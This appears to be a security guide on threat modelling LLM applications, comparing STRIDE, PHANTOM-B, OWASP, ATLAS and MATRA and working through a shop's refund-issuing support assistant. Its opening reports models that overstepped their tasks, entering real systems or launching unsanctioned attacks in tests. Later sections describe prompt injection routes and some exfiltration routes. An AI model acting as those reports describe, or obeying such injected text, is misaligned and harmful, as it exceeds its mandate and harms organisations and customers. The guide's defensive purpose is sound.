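In four more serious incidents, Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Such cases seem to be rare. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case of similar severity.

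Behaviour that is rare in one model can be more common in another. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes tests in which it asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. The model carried out a range of unsanctioned attacks, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Another LLM simulated the entire environment, so no real system was harmed. The institute had also switched off the classifiers designed to block such activity. A recruiting firm can't use these results to estimate how often its own agent would overstep, but they are a reason to repeat its tests when it changes models.

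STRIDE can miss this kind of harm because its categories describe what an adversary does. In the meeting-room example, the agent used its own identity, had permission to edit the calendar and left a complete log. It disclosed nothing and gained no new rights. A team that works through the categories by asking what an intruder might do has little reason to think of a helpful agent with a deadline, although it could stretch "tampering" to cover the cancelled meeting, or "denial of service" to cover the colleagues who lost their room. Some of the harm isn't a security violation. Jenkins and colleagues want the definition of a breach to include discriminatory outcomes and unsafe recommendations, either of which a CV ranker could produce while working as designed.

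To fill the gap, the team can separately ask, for each tool, what happens if the agent uses it on the wrong record, at the wrong time or far too often while trying to do what someone asked. Many of the limits that contain an attacker also work here, because a calendar that blocks the agent from deleting other people's meetings does so whatever the agent's reason. Operations that staff can reverse are especially valuable, since the person who gave the instruction may not notice the result until later.

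### What to record for each threat

The attacker, preconditions, action and consequences belong in every entry. The table lists additional facts that reviewers will need. Where there is no attacker, the team can describe the ordinary request that leads to the harm.

| Threat | Facts to record |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Who can type to the model; any tool with more permission than they have |
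| Indirect prompt injection | Each source that outsiders can write to; the actions and secrets it can reach; any measured attack rate, with the model, date, filters and number of attempts |
| Poisoned retrieval store | Who can add or change documents; how to remove one from the index |
| Poisoned training data | Where the data came from; who could alter it; the last version the team trusts |
| Compromised model or package | Source, version and hash; what the file or package can access when it runs |
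| Disclosure | Where the application checks the user's rights; any confidential text in the prompt |
| Unsafe output | Every program that interprets the output; how the application makes the output safe for it |
| False answers | Decisions that depend on an answer; how a person can check it |
| Runaway cost | The most that one request and one user can spend; who receives the alert |
| Excessive tool permission | What each tool can do, beside what its task requires |
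| Misused authority | Whose identity each tool call carries; how the application restricts it to the current task |
| Persistent memory | Who can cause a note to be saved; when it expires; how to delete it |
| Compromised tool server | Who runs it; the data and credentials it receives; who reviews changes to its descriptions |
| Trust between agents | Which agents can send requests to which; the rights each request carries |
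| Careless approval | How many requests each person handles; what the screen shows; how often people refuse |
| Agent exceeding its task | Actions that are off limits even when they would help; how to stop the agent and reverse what it did |

Few applications face every threat in the table. A team whose application has no memory can write "not applicable because nothing persists between sessions". Reviewers can check that claim, and a developer who later wants to add memory can see which assumption the new feature would break.

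## Methods for finding the threats, and how well they work

Two teams using different methods can list different threats for the same diagram. In the comparison by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, one method identified prompt injection as a threat in every AI process they examined, while another missed it entirely. A team should know what its method tends to miss before relying on the result.

### What a team does with each method

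Most methods start from the parts of the system or a catalogue of known threats, but *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the damage an organisation most wants to avoid.

| Method | What the team does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE per element | Checks each element of the diagram against the categories that usually apply to its type | Harm without an attacker, such as a false answer |
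| PHANTOM-B | Applies eight prompts to each part of the system that contains an LLM | The rest of the system; threats to organisations that train models; countermeasures |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Checks the application against ten ranked risks | Many risks of agents that act by themselves; the priorities of this particular application |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Does the same with ten risks of agents | Risks of a model that is only a component |
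| MITRE ATLAS | Looks up attackers' goals and techniques in a catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit | Harm without an attacker |
| MAESTRO | Divides the system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the surrounding agents, and looks for threats in and between them | Any link to the four questions |
| MATRA | Names the worst damage to each asset and works backwards to possible causes | Threats specific to privacy; attacks that spread between agents |

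STRIDE covers the whole diagram, including the login page and the backups. Its weakness with LLMs is that nothing in its six categories suggests that a sentence in a CV could be an attack. Nagaraja and Bahsi listed prompt injection under tampering in their healthcare study, but they already knew about the attack. A team that had never heard of it might think only of an altered model file when considering tampering.

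The healthcare study applied STRIDE to a single design, so it can't establish how many threats other teams would miss. The follow-up, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, adds diagrams of the steps in each attack, because methods like STRIDE often describe threats too vaguely for anyone to judge how likely they are.

### Eight prompts for the LLM parts

Shostack wrote PHANTOM-B to supply the missing suggestions. Each letter stands for a prompt, and the examples apply them to the recruiting firm.

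| Prompt | A question for the recruiting firm |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Could a sentence in a CV change what the model does? |
| Hallucination | What happens if the model invents a qualification? |
| Anthropomorphisation | Are we expecting the model to obey a rule because an employee would? |
| Non-explainability | Could we tell a rejected applicant why they ranked low? |
| Training issues | Could faulty or poisoned training data have affected the model we chose? |
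| Over-reliance | Which of the model's decisions does nobody check? |
| Missing security engineering | Have we done the ordinary security work on the application? |
| Biases | Does the same CV score lower under a woman's name? |

STRIDE has no category for unfair or unexplained decisions, so several of these questions might never come up without the list. Using CV screening as an example, Shostack warns against asking the model for its reasons, because it will produce a plausible account instead of an accurate one. A firm screening CVs needs other evidence, such as a record of which job requirements each CV met.

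The eight entries overlap, and Shostack intends them as prompts, not categories. Suppose the model ranks women lower because of its training data and no recruiter notices. A team could find this problem through the prompts on training, over-reliance or bias, and doesn't need to decide which one it belongs under.

PHANTOM-B has gaps too. None of its prompts mentions cost, persistent memory or compromised tool servers. A team could find the risk of runaway costs under STRIDE's denial of service category, and Shostack expects teams to apply STRIDE or something like it to the whole system as well. The list is only for organisations that call a model, so the recruiting firm would need another source for threats to the training process if it trained its own. Shostack deliberately leaves out countermeasures because he thinks they change faster than the threats.

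Shostack also rates the effort each method takes: "low" to learn and to use for PHANTOM-B, "high" on both for ATLAS, and "low" to learn but "medium" to use for the OWASP list for LLM applications. Shostack wrote PHANTOM-B and sells training in threat modelling, and the ratings are based on judgement rather than a test. They seem plausible for a team of developers. Security staff may find ATLAS easier than Shostack rates it, since most of its tactics overlap with those in ATT&CK, an older MITRE catalogue that many of them already know.

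Shostack rates the effort to learn MAESTRO as "very high" because it doesn't follow the four questions, but didn't evaluate its content. MAESTRO's layers could suit a company that builds a whole platform for agents. A recruiting firm that calls a hosted model controls only some of those layers, so it would spend much of its time on parts it can't change.

### Choosing between the OWASP lists

OWASP's LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while its agentic list covers models that have tools and memory and can act on other systems, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by the security company Invicti. The agentic list first appeared on 9 December 2025. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents among the agentic list's risks.

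If the recruiting firm's model only returns scores, the LLM list is probably enough. If the model chooses which tools to run, the team needs both. An appendix to the LLM list links each risk to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, so a team can start with the ten short entries and look up detailed attack techniques only for the risks that apply.

OWASP (2026) published its current list of LLM risks in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* links the changes to the growing use of agents and retrieval, and to new attack techniques.

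| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | In brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text in the input redirects the model |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The application reveals confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A supplier's model or package is faulty or malicious |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the data or the model |
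| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests use far more computing than the operator planned for |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | People or programs act on false output |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Users extract the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Retrieval's search by meaning has flaws |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other programs treat the output as safe |

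### How OWASP ranked the risks

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort. Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want a single unusual year of data to outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

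These figures come from ReversingLabs, which interviewed Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, and they match Invicti's account of the document. OWASP's press release (2026) mentions only "thousands of real-world incidents". *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the weights and the count of 6,639, and notes that Wilson is also an executive at Exabeam, a security company.

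The rankings from the practitioners' vote and from the incidents differed most for two risks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents.

How could prompt injection stay first? Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the ranks. A risk that came first in the vote and eleventh on incidents would have a weighted average of

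0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the incidents agreed, would average about 2 and take first place. So OWASP presumably combined something finer than ranks, such as each risk's share of the votes, or it made an exception for prompt injection. If it combined scores on a common scale, prompt injection stays ahead of a rival as long as

0.75 × (lead in the vote) > 0.25 × (deficit on incidents)

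With these weights, and with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, a risk that leads another by 0.3 in the vote ranks higher even if it trails by almost 0.9 on recorded incidents. A risk that worries practitioners enough can therefore stay at the top with almost no recorded incidents.

### Why there are so few recorded injections

OWASP attributes the low count of reported prompt injection incidents to defences that reduce the number of successful attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the OWASP list: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count would rise if organisations stopped spending money on protection.

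Defences may be keeping nearly every attack out of the record, but Van hamme and colleagues cite benchmarks in which existing defences gave limited and inconsistent protection. Filters that often fail seem unlikely to stop nearly every attack. Both claims could be true if most of the protection comes from outside the model. For example, a hostile CV may fool the recruiting firm's LLM, but if the application has no tool for sending email, nothing happens that anyone would report.

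The explanation is also hard to refute with the incident count, because a high number of injections would have supported ranking injection first, and OWASP takes a low number as evidence of strong defences. At least three other causes could account for the same low number.

Victims may not report the attacks, or even notice them. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in widely used products, so a firm whose private recruiting tool leaked CVs has no such product to list, and it has good reason to keep quiet. When an applicant raises their own score with a hidden sentence, there is no obvious victim to report it. The public dataset *genai incidents*, for example, which links to OWASP's categories, has sources that include the public list of software vulnerabilities and several AI incident trackers, all of which depend on someone making the event known.

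Injections may also appear in the records under other names. EchoLeak combined an injected instruction, a leak of confidential text and an unsafe image address, so a classifier could reasonably assign it to any of three entries on OWASP's list. If the public report described only the leaked data, the classifier could not identify the injection.

Alternatively, practitioners may overrate the risk. Shostack remarks that prompt injections became famous because they are easy to demonstrate and often funny. Those qualities make an attack memorable, but they aren't evidence that it is likely. Even if the risk is overrated for today's applications, it could grow as more of them gain tools worth attacking.

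Better data could distinguish these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences suppress attacks | Logs contain many blocked attempts, and similar applications without the defences suffer many more successful ones |
| Victims don't report or notice | Confidential records from insurers and investigators contain a much larger share of injections than public databases |
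| Records use other categories | Specialists who reread a random sample of disclosure and excessive-agency incidents often find an injection behind them |
| Practitioners overrate the risk | Applications that read strangers' text, have weak defences and keep good logs still record few attempts |

More than one explanation may be true. Comparing defended and undefended applications would be especially useful, because organisations could also use the results to decide which defences are worth paying for. Researchers would need to match the applications carefully, since the organisations that spend most on defence may also attract the most attackers.

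Similar caution applies to misinformation, because the incident record may exaggerate how common it is compared with attacks that leave no visible trace. False answers are unusually easy to spot; Shostack's example is an invented bibliographic reference, which anyone can look up. Invicti calls the gap on misinformation between the vote and the incidents dangerous, because a wrong answer can now trigger a tool or end up in working code.

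There is stronger evidence for excessive agency, which ranks high in both the vote and the incidents. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, objected in an interview with ReversingLabs that restricting agents also stops them from finding and closing their own security gaps. He would rather detect failures quickly than add approval steps. Quick detection could work for a mistaken calendar entry, which staff can correct, but it would help less after an agent had emailed applicants' details to a stranger.

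For a single application, the order of the list matters less than the entries. Improper output handling fell to last place even though OWASP widened its scope to include programs that automatically load links in a model's output. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec project, told ReversingLabs that the risk fell because the others became more urgent, not because output handling had become safe. If the recruiting application displays the model's answers in a web page, the firm should examine this risk as carefully as those near the top of the list.

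### Working backwards from the damage

MATRA gives each application its own ranking. The team first draws a data flow diagram and lists the assets in it, such as databases and passwords. It then asks the people responsible for the business to rate how bad it would be, from "low" to "moderate" to "high", if someone read, altered or blocked access to each asset.

Each serious outcome becomes the root of an attack tree, which breaks it down into the objectives an attacker must achieve, the techniques that could achieve each objective, and the specific routes through the application. Teams look up techniques in the OWASP lists and ATLAS, so MATRA still depends on these catalogues, but it adds a way to decide which entries matter.

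For each route, the team estimates a likelihood from the attacker's skill and the strength of the existing controls. An attacker needs only one route to each objective but must achieve every objective. The likelihood of an objective is therefore that of its easiest route, and the likelihood of the whole outcome is that of its hardest objective:

likelihood of outcome = min over objectives (max over routes)

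The risk is this likelihood multiplied by the impact. Each runs from 1 (low) to 3 (high), so the worst possible score is 9.

Van hamme and colleagues demonstrated the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In their scenario, a developer runs an online booking platform, instructs the agent through the messaging app Telegram and lets it answer customers' support emails. The agent can run commands, browse the web and change the live customer database. It runs without a sandbox, which is the default. The researchers identified seven assets and nine harmful outcomes, and rated eight of the outcomes as high impact. They considered four sources of threat: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents.

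The study gives scores for three outcomes before and after extra controls.

| Outcome | Source | Default score | Score with extra controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' records stolen | Malicious customer | 9 | 9 with a sandbox that has no network access; 3 after also restricting email recipients and cleaning web addresses out of replies |
| Booking platform overloaded | Competitor | 9 | 3 with limits on database queries |
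| Booking records corrupted | Accident | 6 | 3 with read-only access to the database |

In the theft, a customer hides instructions in an email attachment. The theft succeeds only if the agent follows the instructions and the records leave the system. The sandbox stops the agent from uploading the records with a command, but the score stays at 9 because the agent can still send them by email or put them in an image address that Telegram loads automatically. Both routes run outside the sandbox. Closing them lowers the score to 3, although the likelihood of the injection itself stays high.

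A team that knew only that sandboxes are a good defence might have stopped after the first control, but the attack tree shows that this control blocks only one of several routes. The tree also helps the team notice accidents, because the analysis starts with damage and doesn't assume an attacker. In the corruption case, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent leaves out the word "unpaid" when it writes the database command and cancels paid bookings too.

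Some of the lower scores look optimistic. Restricting email to approved recipients is less effective when the attacker is a customer, because a support agent has to be able to reply to customers. If the approved list includes every customer, the attacker can ask the agent to reply with the records. The application would also have to check that each reply contains only the recipient's own data. Read-only access prevents the corruption but also stops the agent from cancelling bookings, which is what the developer asked it to do. Van hamme and colleagues mention that a person could instead confirm each change before the database saves it, so the agent could still cancel bookings.

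The scores also depend on choices that a reader could miss. The study rates the impact of accidental database corruption as moderate and that of deliberate corruption as high. MATRA gives an outcome the highest impact rating from any source, so accidental corruption scores 2 × 3 = 6 instead of the 4 it would score with its own rating.

Taking only the easiest route can understate the danger when there are several. If an attacker has three independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

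1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

The formula would still use the likelihood of a single route. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend looking at the full set of routes as well as the easiest one.

All of the likelihoods came from expert judgement, and the deployment existed only on paper, so the study doesn't establish how often attacks on a real OpenClaw agent succeed. Its scores are better for comparing two designs of the same application than for predicting losses. Van hamme and colleagues suggest improving the estimates with results from attack tests or operational logs. They have applied MATRA only to a single agent, and expect that it may need extending for systems of several agents.

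MATRA takes more work than a checklist because it needs time from both security specialists and the business. A sensible compromise for the recruiting firm would be to use STRIDE and PHANTOM-B on the whole application and draw attack trees for only the two or three worst outcomes, such as a leak of every applicant's details.

### Threat models drafted by an LLM

All of these methods take staff time, so researchers have tried having an LLM write the first draft. In an early test for ThreMoLIA, Jedrzejewski and colleagues had ChatGPT model the threats to one simple LLM application and found the results encouraging enough to continue. Bandara and colleagues' ASTRIDE automates more of the work. It uses models that can read images to interpret the team's diagram, then a reasoning model to identify threats using STRIDE with an added category for attacks on agents.

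A single simple application is too small a sample to establish how often such a tool would fail on a complicated one. A useful test would count both the threats it misses and the false ones it adds. Suppose specialists have agreed on 20 real threats to a system, and a tool lists 30, of which 15 match theirs. Then

share of known threats found = 15 / 20 = 75%

share of the tool's entries that match = 15 / 30 = 50%

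Neither percentage is enough to judge the tool. One of the five missed threats might let a stranger empty the database. Some of the 15 extra entries might be real threats that the specialists overlooked, so somebody has to examine them before calling them false. Testers should also run the tool several times on the same diagram, because an LLM can give a different answer each time.

An organisation can run a small version of this test using old threat models for systems whose weaknesses it has since discovered. It should choose systems whose threat models and incidents are not public, in case the LLM learned the answers in training. It should also check where the tool sends the documents, since a diagram annotated with known weaknesses would help an attacker.

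Automated tools still depend on the diagram. If the team left out the arrow from the recruiter's browser to the internet, a tool that reads only the diagram is unlikely to find the leak through image addresses. A tool that also reads the source code might find it, but it couldn't detect a permission that an administrator changed on the live system.

The order of work probably matters as well. People who start with the tool's fluent draft may accept it and stop looking for threats, which is the over-reliance that PHANTOM-B warns about. If the team writes its own list before opening the tool's, it can compare the two to find what each missed.

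## A worked example: a support assistant that can issue refunds

An online kitchen equipment shop answers its customers by email. It wants a hosted LLM to read each email, retrieve order records and help articles, and draft a reply for staff to send. The model can also issue refunds of up to $50 without human approval. The shop and all its figures for emails, refunds and staff are fictional.

### The completed review entry

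The team fills in this form before it builds anything:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | example-model-2026-09-01, a fixed snapshot |
| Purpose | Drafts replies to customers; issues refunds |
| Business owner | Head of customer support |
| Technical owner | Lead developer of the support system |
| Data in, and who writes it | Emails (personal data; anyone); order records (personal data; the shop's software and, in delivery notes, customers); help articles (public; support staff) |
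| Data out, and where it goes | Draft replies, to support staff; refund requests, to the payment service |
| Hosting | The provider's servers |
| Access | Reads any customer's order; refunds up to $50 per order; cannot send email |
| Decision authority | Decides on refunds alone; staff decide which replies to send |
| Model hash and training data | Unknown; the provider publishes neither |
| How long the provider keeps prompts | Unknown; the legal department will ask |
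| Other models that may answer a request | Unknown; the lead developer will ask |

Before launch, the reviewer can insist that the provider say how long it keeps prompts and whether it sends some requests to another model, since both questions are easy for it to answer. The provider is unlikely to release the hash or the training data, so the reviewer has to decide whether the shop can do without them.

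Reviewers should also question "Reads any customer's order." The assistant answers one customer at a time, but its lookup tool uses a database account that can read everyone's orders.

Under the tiers in *AI Security Governance*, the application scores 3 each for data sensitivity, decision authority, system access and external exposure, and 1 for its reputable supplier. The total of 13 puts it in the top tier, so it gets a full security assessment and a design review.

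### The diagram and its trust boundaries

The team lists the flows in its data flow diagram, with the people who can influence the text in each.

| Flow | Who can influence the text | Trust boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the support inbox | Anyone | Internet to shop |
| Inbox to prompt assembly | Anyone | Outsiders' text to prompt |
| Order database to prompt assembly | The shop's software; customers, through delivery notes | Outsiders' text to prompt |
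| Help articles to prompt assembly | Support staff | None |
| Prompt assembly to model | Everyone above | Shop to provider |
| Model to output handling | Everyone above | Provider to shop |
| Output handling to order lookup | Everyone above | Model's output to tool |
| Output handling to refund tool and payment service | Everyone above | Model's output to tool; shop to payment company |
| Draft reply to staff, then to the customer | Everyone above; staff make the final edit | Shop to internet |

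The order database isn't all the shop's own text, because customers write the delivery notes, such as "leave it with the neighbour", and the model reads those notes with the rest of the record. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes the same weakness at a bank. Vissers and Van hamme sent a transfer of €0.02 with an instruction in its description. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description, and the instruction could turn its answer into a phishing message. Their company sells security for AI agents, but reviewers can easily check any design for this weakness by looking for fields in the record that an outsider can fill in.

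### From an email to the refund tool

Suppose a customer who bought an $18 mug emails the shop to say that it arrived broken and that the shop's policy on damaged gifts is to refund the price plus $30. Prompt assembly combines the email with the order record and the help articles, and the model requests a refund of $48. The refund tool pays because $48 is below its limit.

The email never tells the model to abandon its task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 test cases of this kind. In one, a buyer submits evidence claiming a refund of $1,074.99, although the order record authorises only $899.99. Without a defence, such attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average across five models, the newest of which are now several versions old. Checking each tool call against a policy for the task only reduced the rate to 15.4%. The task needs the refund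 tool, so a rule about which tools may run would allow the call.

A filter that removed suspicious text did better. It cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue, but attacks that misstated a fact, such as the authorised amount, still worked 12.1% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. One general system they tested, which tracks where every value came from, reduced successful attacks to 1.3% but completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks. The shop's problem is much simpler because it has one refund tool. The model can send that tool an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The shop's code can then take the amount from the order record, pay it to the original card and refuse a second refund on the same order. The customer with the broken mug then gets at most $18,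 whatever the email says about policy.

The code still can't check whether the mug is broken. Zhang and colleagues use the term "misinformation" for a false claim about something the customer is entitled to report, and detecting it usually takes independent evidence. Customers could lie to the shop before it used an LLM, but an employee who reads 50 nearly identical emails about broken mugs will probably become suspicious. The model handles each email separately, so it would miss the pattern.

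Having staff read every draft doesn't help much either, because the refund has already gone out by then and the draft may look like an ordinary apology. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which most attacks had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Participants managed this thousands of times, and at least once against each of the 13 models. The shop therefore needs a check on the refund request itself.

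### From an email to another customer's order

An attacker can ask about their own order and add an instruction to look up order 1042 as well. The lookup tool can read every order, so it returns another customer's name, address and purchases, which the model puts in the draft reply. The reply, including the address, looks plausible, so a member of staff sends it.

A similar attack has worked on a realistic system. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* describes a demonstration in which a researcher emailed instructions to a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent replied with the contents of a customer database, without any action by an employee. The researcher's diagnosis was that "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, the researchers' own summary, that injection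 no longer works and earned them an $8,000 reward. The fix blocked only one wording, though, so the shop would do better to remove the assistant's access.

The shop's code should pass the sender's identity straight to the lookup tool, which returns only that customer's orders. AWS lists a mitigation of this type, a permissions check that keeps authentication details separate from the prompt.

The code also has to identify who sent the email, and Heaton (2026) warns in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that a sender can forge the From address. Heaton describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire used forged addresses to make companies' chatbots send phishing emails from their real support accounts. The shop can make forgery much less useful by sending replies only to the address stored with the order. If someone forges a customer's address, the customer then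 receives an odd email and the forger learns nothing.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a stricter option, in which the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. In its customer-service example, one action retrieves a link to the customer's last order. If the shop adopted this and required a login to open the link, the model would have no order data to leak. But it also couldn't answer questions about delivery dates, which make up much of what customers write about. The refund path would still need its limits, because a customer's own email could still influence which action the model chooses.

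### Eight threats

AWS recommends writing each threat as a single sentence with a fixed structure. For this shop, one would read: "A customer with a paid order can write an email that makes the model request an undeserved refund, which leads to a payment the shop does not owe, reducing its funds." AWS also wants at least one control that prevents each threat and one that detects it, and the mitigation column lists them in that order.

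| Threat | Entry point | Consequence | Mitigation | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refund | Email text | The shop pays money it doesn't owe | Daily limit in the payment code; alert at half the limit | Payments developer | Replace the model with a script that always requests a refund |
| Inflated amount | False policy or price in an email | A refund exceeds the price paid | Code takes the amount from the order record; alert if a refund exceeds it | Payments developer | Claim $48 for an $18 mug |
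| Disclosure of another customer's order | Email that names the order | A stranger learns an address and purchases | Lookup returns only the sender's orders; log of refused lookups | Lead developer | Ask for a test customer's order from another address |
| Forged sender | From address | Someone poses as a customer | Replies go only to the address on the order; alert when addresses differ | Email administrator | Forge the From address and ask for a reply elsewhere |
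| Instruction in an order record | Delivery note | The model follows a customer's text as if the shop wrote it | Prompt omits delivery notes; weekly search of notes for instructions | Lead developer | Place an order with an instruction in the note |
| False promise | None; the model errs | The shop may have to honour a policy it never had | Staff check promises against help articles; monthly sample of sent replies | Head of support | Ask about a case that no article covers |
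| Mistaken refund | None; the model errs | A customer receives money by accident | One refund per order; daily comparison with payment records | Finance manager | Send the same complaint twice |
| Exhausted limit | A flood of emails | Genuine customers wait for refunds | Staff handle requests beyond the limit; alert when the code reaches it | Head of support | Use up the limit, then send a genuine request |

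To test for undeserved refunds, the team replaces the model with a script that requests a refund for every email. If the payments stop at the limit, they will also stop when an attacker has complete control of the model, so the team doesn't need to invent clever attacks.

Two of the threats, invented policy and mistaken refunds, involve no attacker. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like policy. A mistaken refund can happen without a call to the refund tool. In the hypothetical booking platform that Van hamme and colleagues analysed, the agent cancels paid bookings by mistake, and separate payment software then attempts to refund them. A limit inside the refund tool would not catch this, so the shop should put its limit in the payment code, where it applies to every automatic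 refund.

### What the shop could lose

Suppose 200 hostile emails arrive each day, each about a different order on which the tool could refund $50. This could happen if someone posts a promising wording on a forum and ordinary customers try it. If 2% of the emails succeed, the expected loss is

200 × 0.02 × $50 = $200 a day

The shop's 2% figure could easily be wrong. In July 2026, Schneier on Security reported single-attempt attack success rates of 0.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark of indirect injection. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested agents against customers who try to talk them into concessions, and the success rate for a shopping hotline was roughly 13% to 17%. That study covered older models and scored only the first reply, with no tools connected, so no agent could have paid anyone.

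Even an accurate average would leave out something important. A rate of 2% could mean that every email has a 2% chance. It could also mean that one wording in 50 works every time and the other 49 never do. The expected loss on the first day is the same $200. On the second day, everyone sends the wording that worked, and the loss is

200 × 1 × $50 = $10,000

The truth is probably somewhere between the two. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. At a 50% success rate, the shop would lose $5,000 a day. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Switching models may not help, because attacks that had broken the most robust model succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others in the competition. Attackers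 in the competition could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound. A customer of the shop sees less, but can still tell whether an attack worked by whether the refund arrives.

The benchmark figures from July also suggest that success is concentrated in certain places. If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

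1 − 0.969¹⁵ ≈ 38%

The reported figure is 20.0%. Some scenarios are presumably much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts on the hard ones achieve little. The shop has only one scenario and doesn't know in advance whether it is easy to attack.

Now suppose the payment code refuses to pay more than $1,000 a day in automatic refunds.

| Success rate | Source of the figure | Daily loss without the limit | Most the shop can lose with it |
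|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Claude Opus 5, single attempt | $20 | $1,000 |
| 2% | Invented for this example | $200 | $1,000 |
| 17% | Average in Zhang and colleagues' tests, without a defence | $1,700 | $1,000 |
| 50% | A reused wording that works half the time | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| 100% | A reused wording that always works | $10,000 | $1,000 |

The last column is the same in every row because the limit doesn't depend on the model, the wording or the number of emails. A limit on what the application can do bounds the loss even from attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a success rate describes only attacks that somebody has already tried, and it can change overnight. Similarly, if the lookup tool can return only the sender's own orders, it doesn't matter how often the model tries to look up someone else's.

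If 200 refund requests arrive at once and the code checks them against the daily limit before any payment has finished, all of them may pass. The code should therefore reserve each amount before paying it. The limit should also cover any 24-hour period, because if the total resets at midnight, an attacker can take $1,000 just before and $1,000 just after.

A daily limit also does little against an attack that nobody notices, since $1,000 a day adds up to $30,000 in a month. When the total reaches the limit, the code should stop automatic refunds until a person has looked at the emails that led to them.

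The limit can delay refunds to honest customers. If genuine refunds come to $600 a day, $400 of the limit is left, which is enough for eight hostile refunds. With 200 independent attempts a day, each with a 2% chance of success, more than eight would succeed on about one day in 50, and some refunds would then have to wait for a member of staff.

### Three designs

The shop makes 40 genuine refunds a day. Thirty are for $20 or less and total $300, and the other ten also total $300. Staff need three minutes to approve a refund the model has prepared and six to make one themselves. Their time costs $30 an hour. The comparison assumes attackers ask for the largest refund that needs no approval, and staff refuse every hostile request they see.

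| | Automatic refunds up to $50 | Human approval above $20 | No refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected daily loss at a 2% success rate | $200 | $80 | None through the tool |
| Daily loss if every hostile email works and there is no total limit | $10,000 | $4,000 | None through the tool |
| Total limit that leaves room for genuine refunds | $1,000 | $500 | Not needed |
| Daily staff time on genuine refunds | None | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
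| Daily cost of that time | None | $15 | $120 |
| Expected loss plus staff cost | $200 | $95 | $120 |

Requiring approval for refunds above $20 is the cheapest design at a 2% success rate, but only between 0.25% and about 2.6%. Below that range, fully automatic refunds cost less, and above it, having no refund tool costs less. The July benchmark rates for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fall on opposite sides of the range, so a shop that chooses its design by expected cost could need a different design if it changes models.

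The most the shop can lose in a day is a better basis for the choice. Requiring staff approval for refunds above $20 takes the larger refunds out of the automatic total, so the shop can lower the daily limit to $500 without delaying many honest customers. This halves the maximum daily loss and takes half an hour of staff time.

Human approval has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Microsoft recommends requiring confirmation for high-risk actions but lists the work involved as one of them. An attacker could add to that work by requesting refunds above $20. If all 200 hostile emails reached the approval queue, checking them would take ten hours, and tired staff might start approving requests without reading them.

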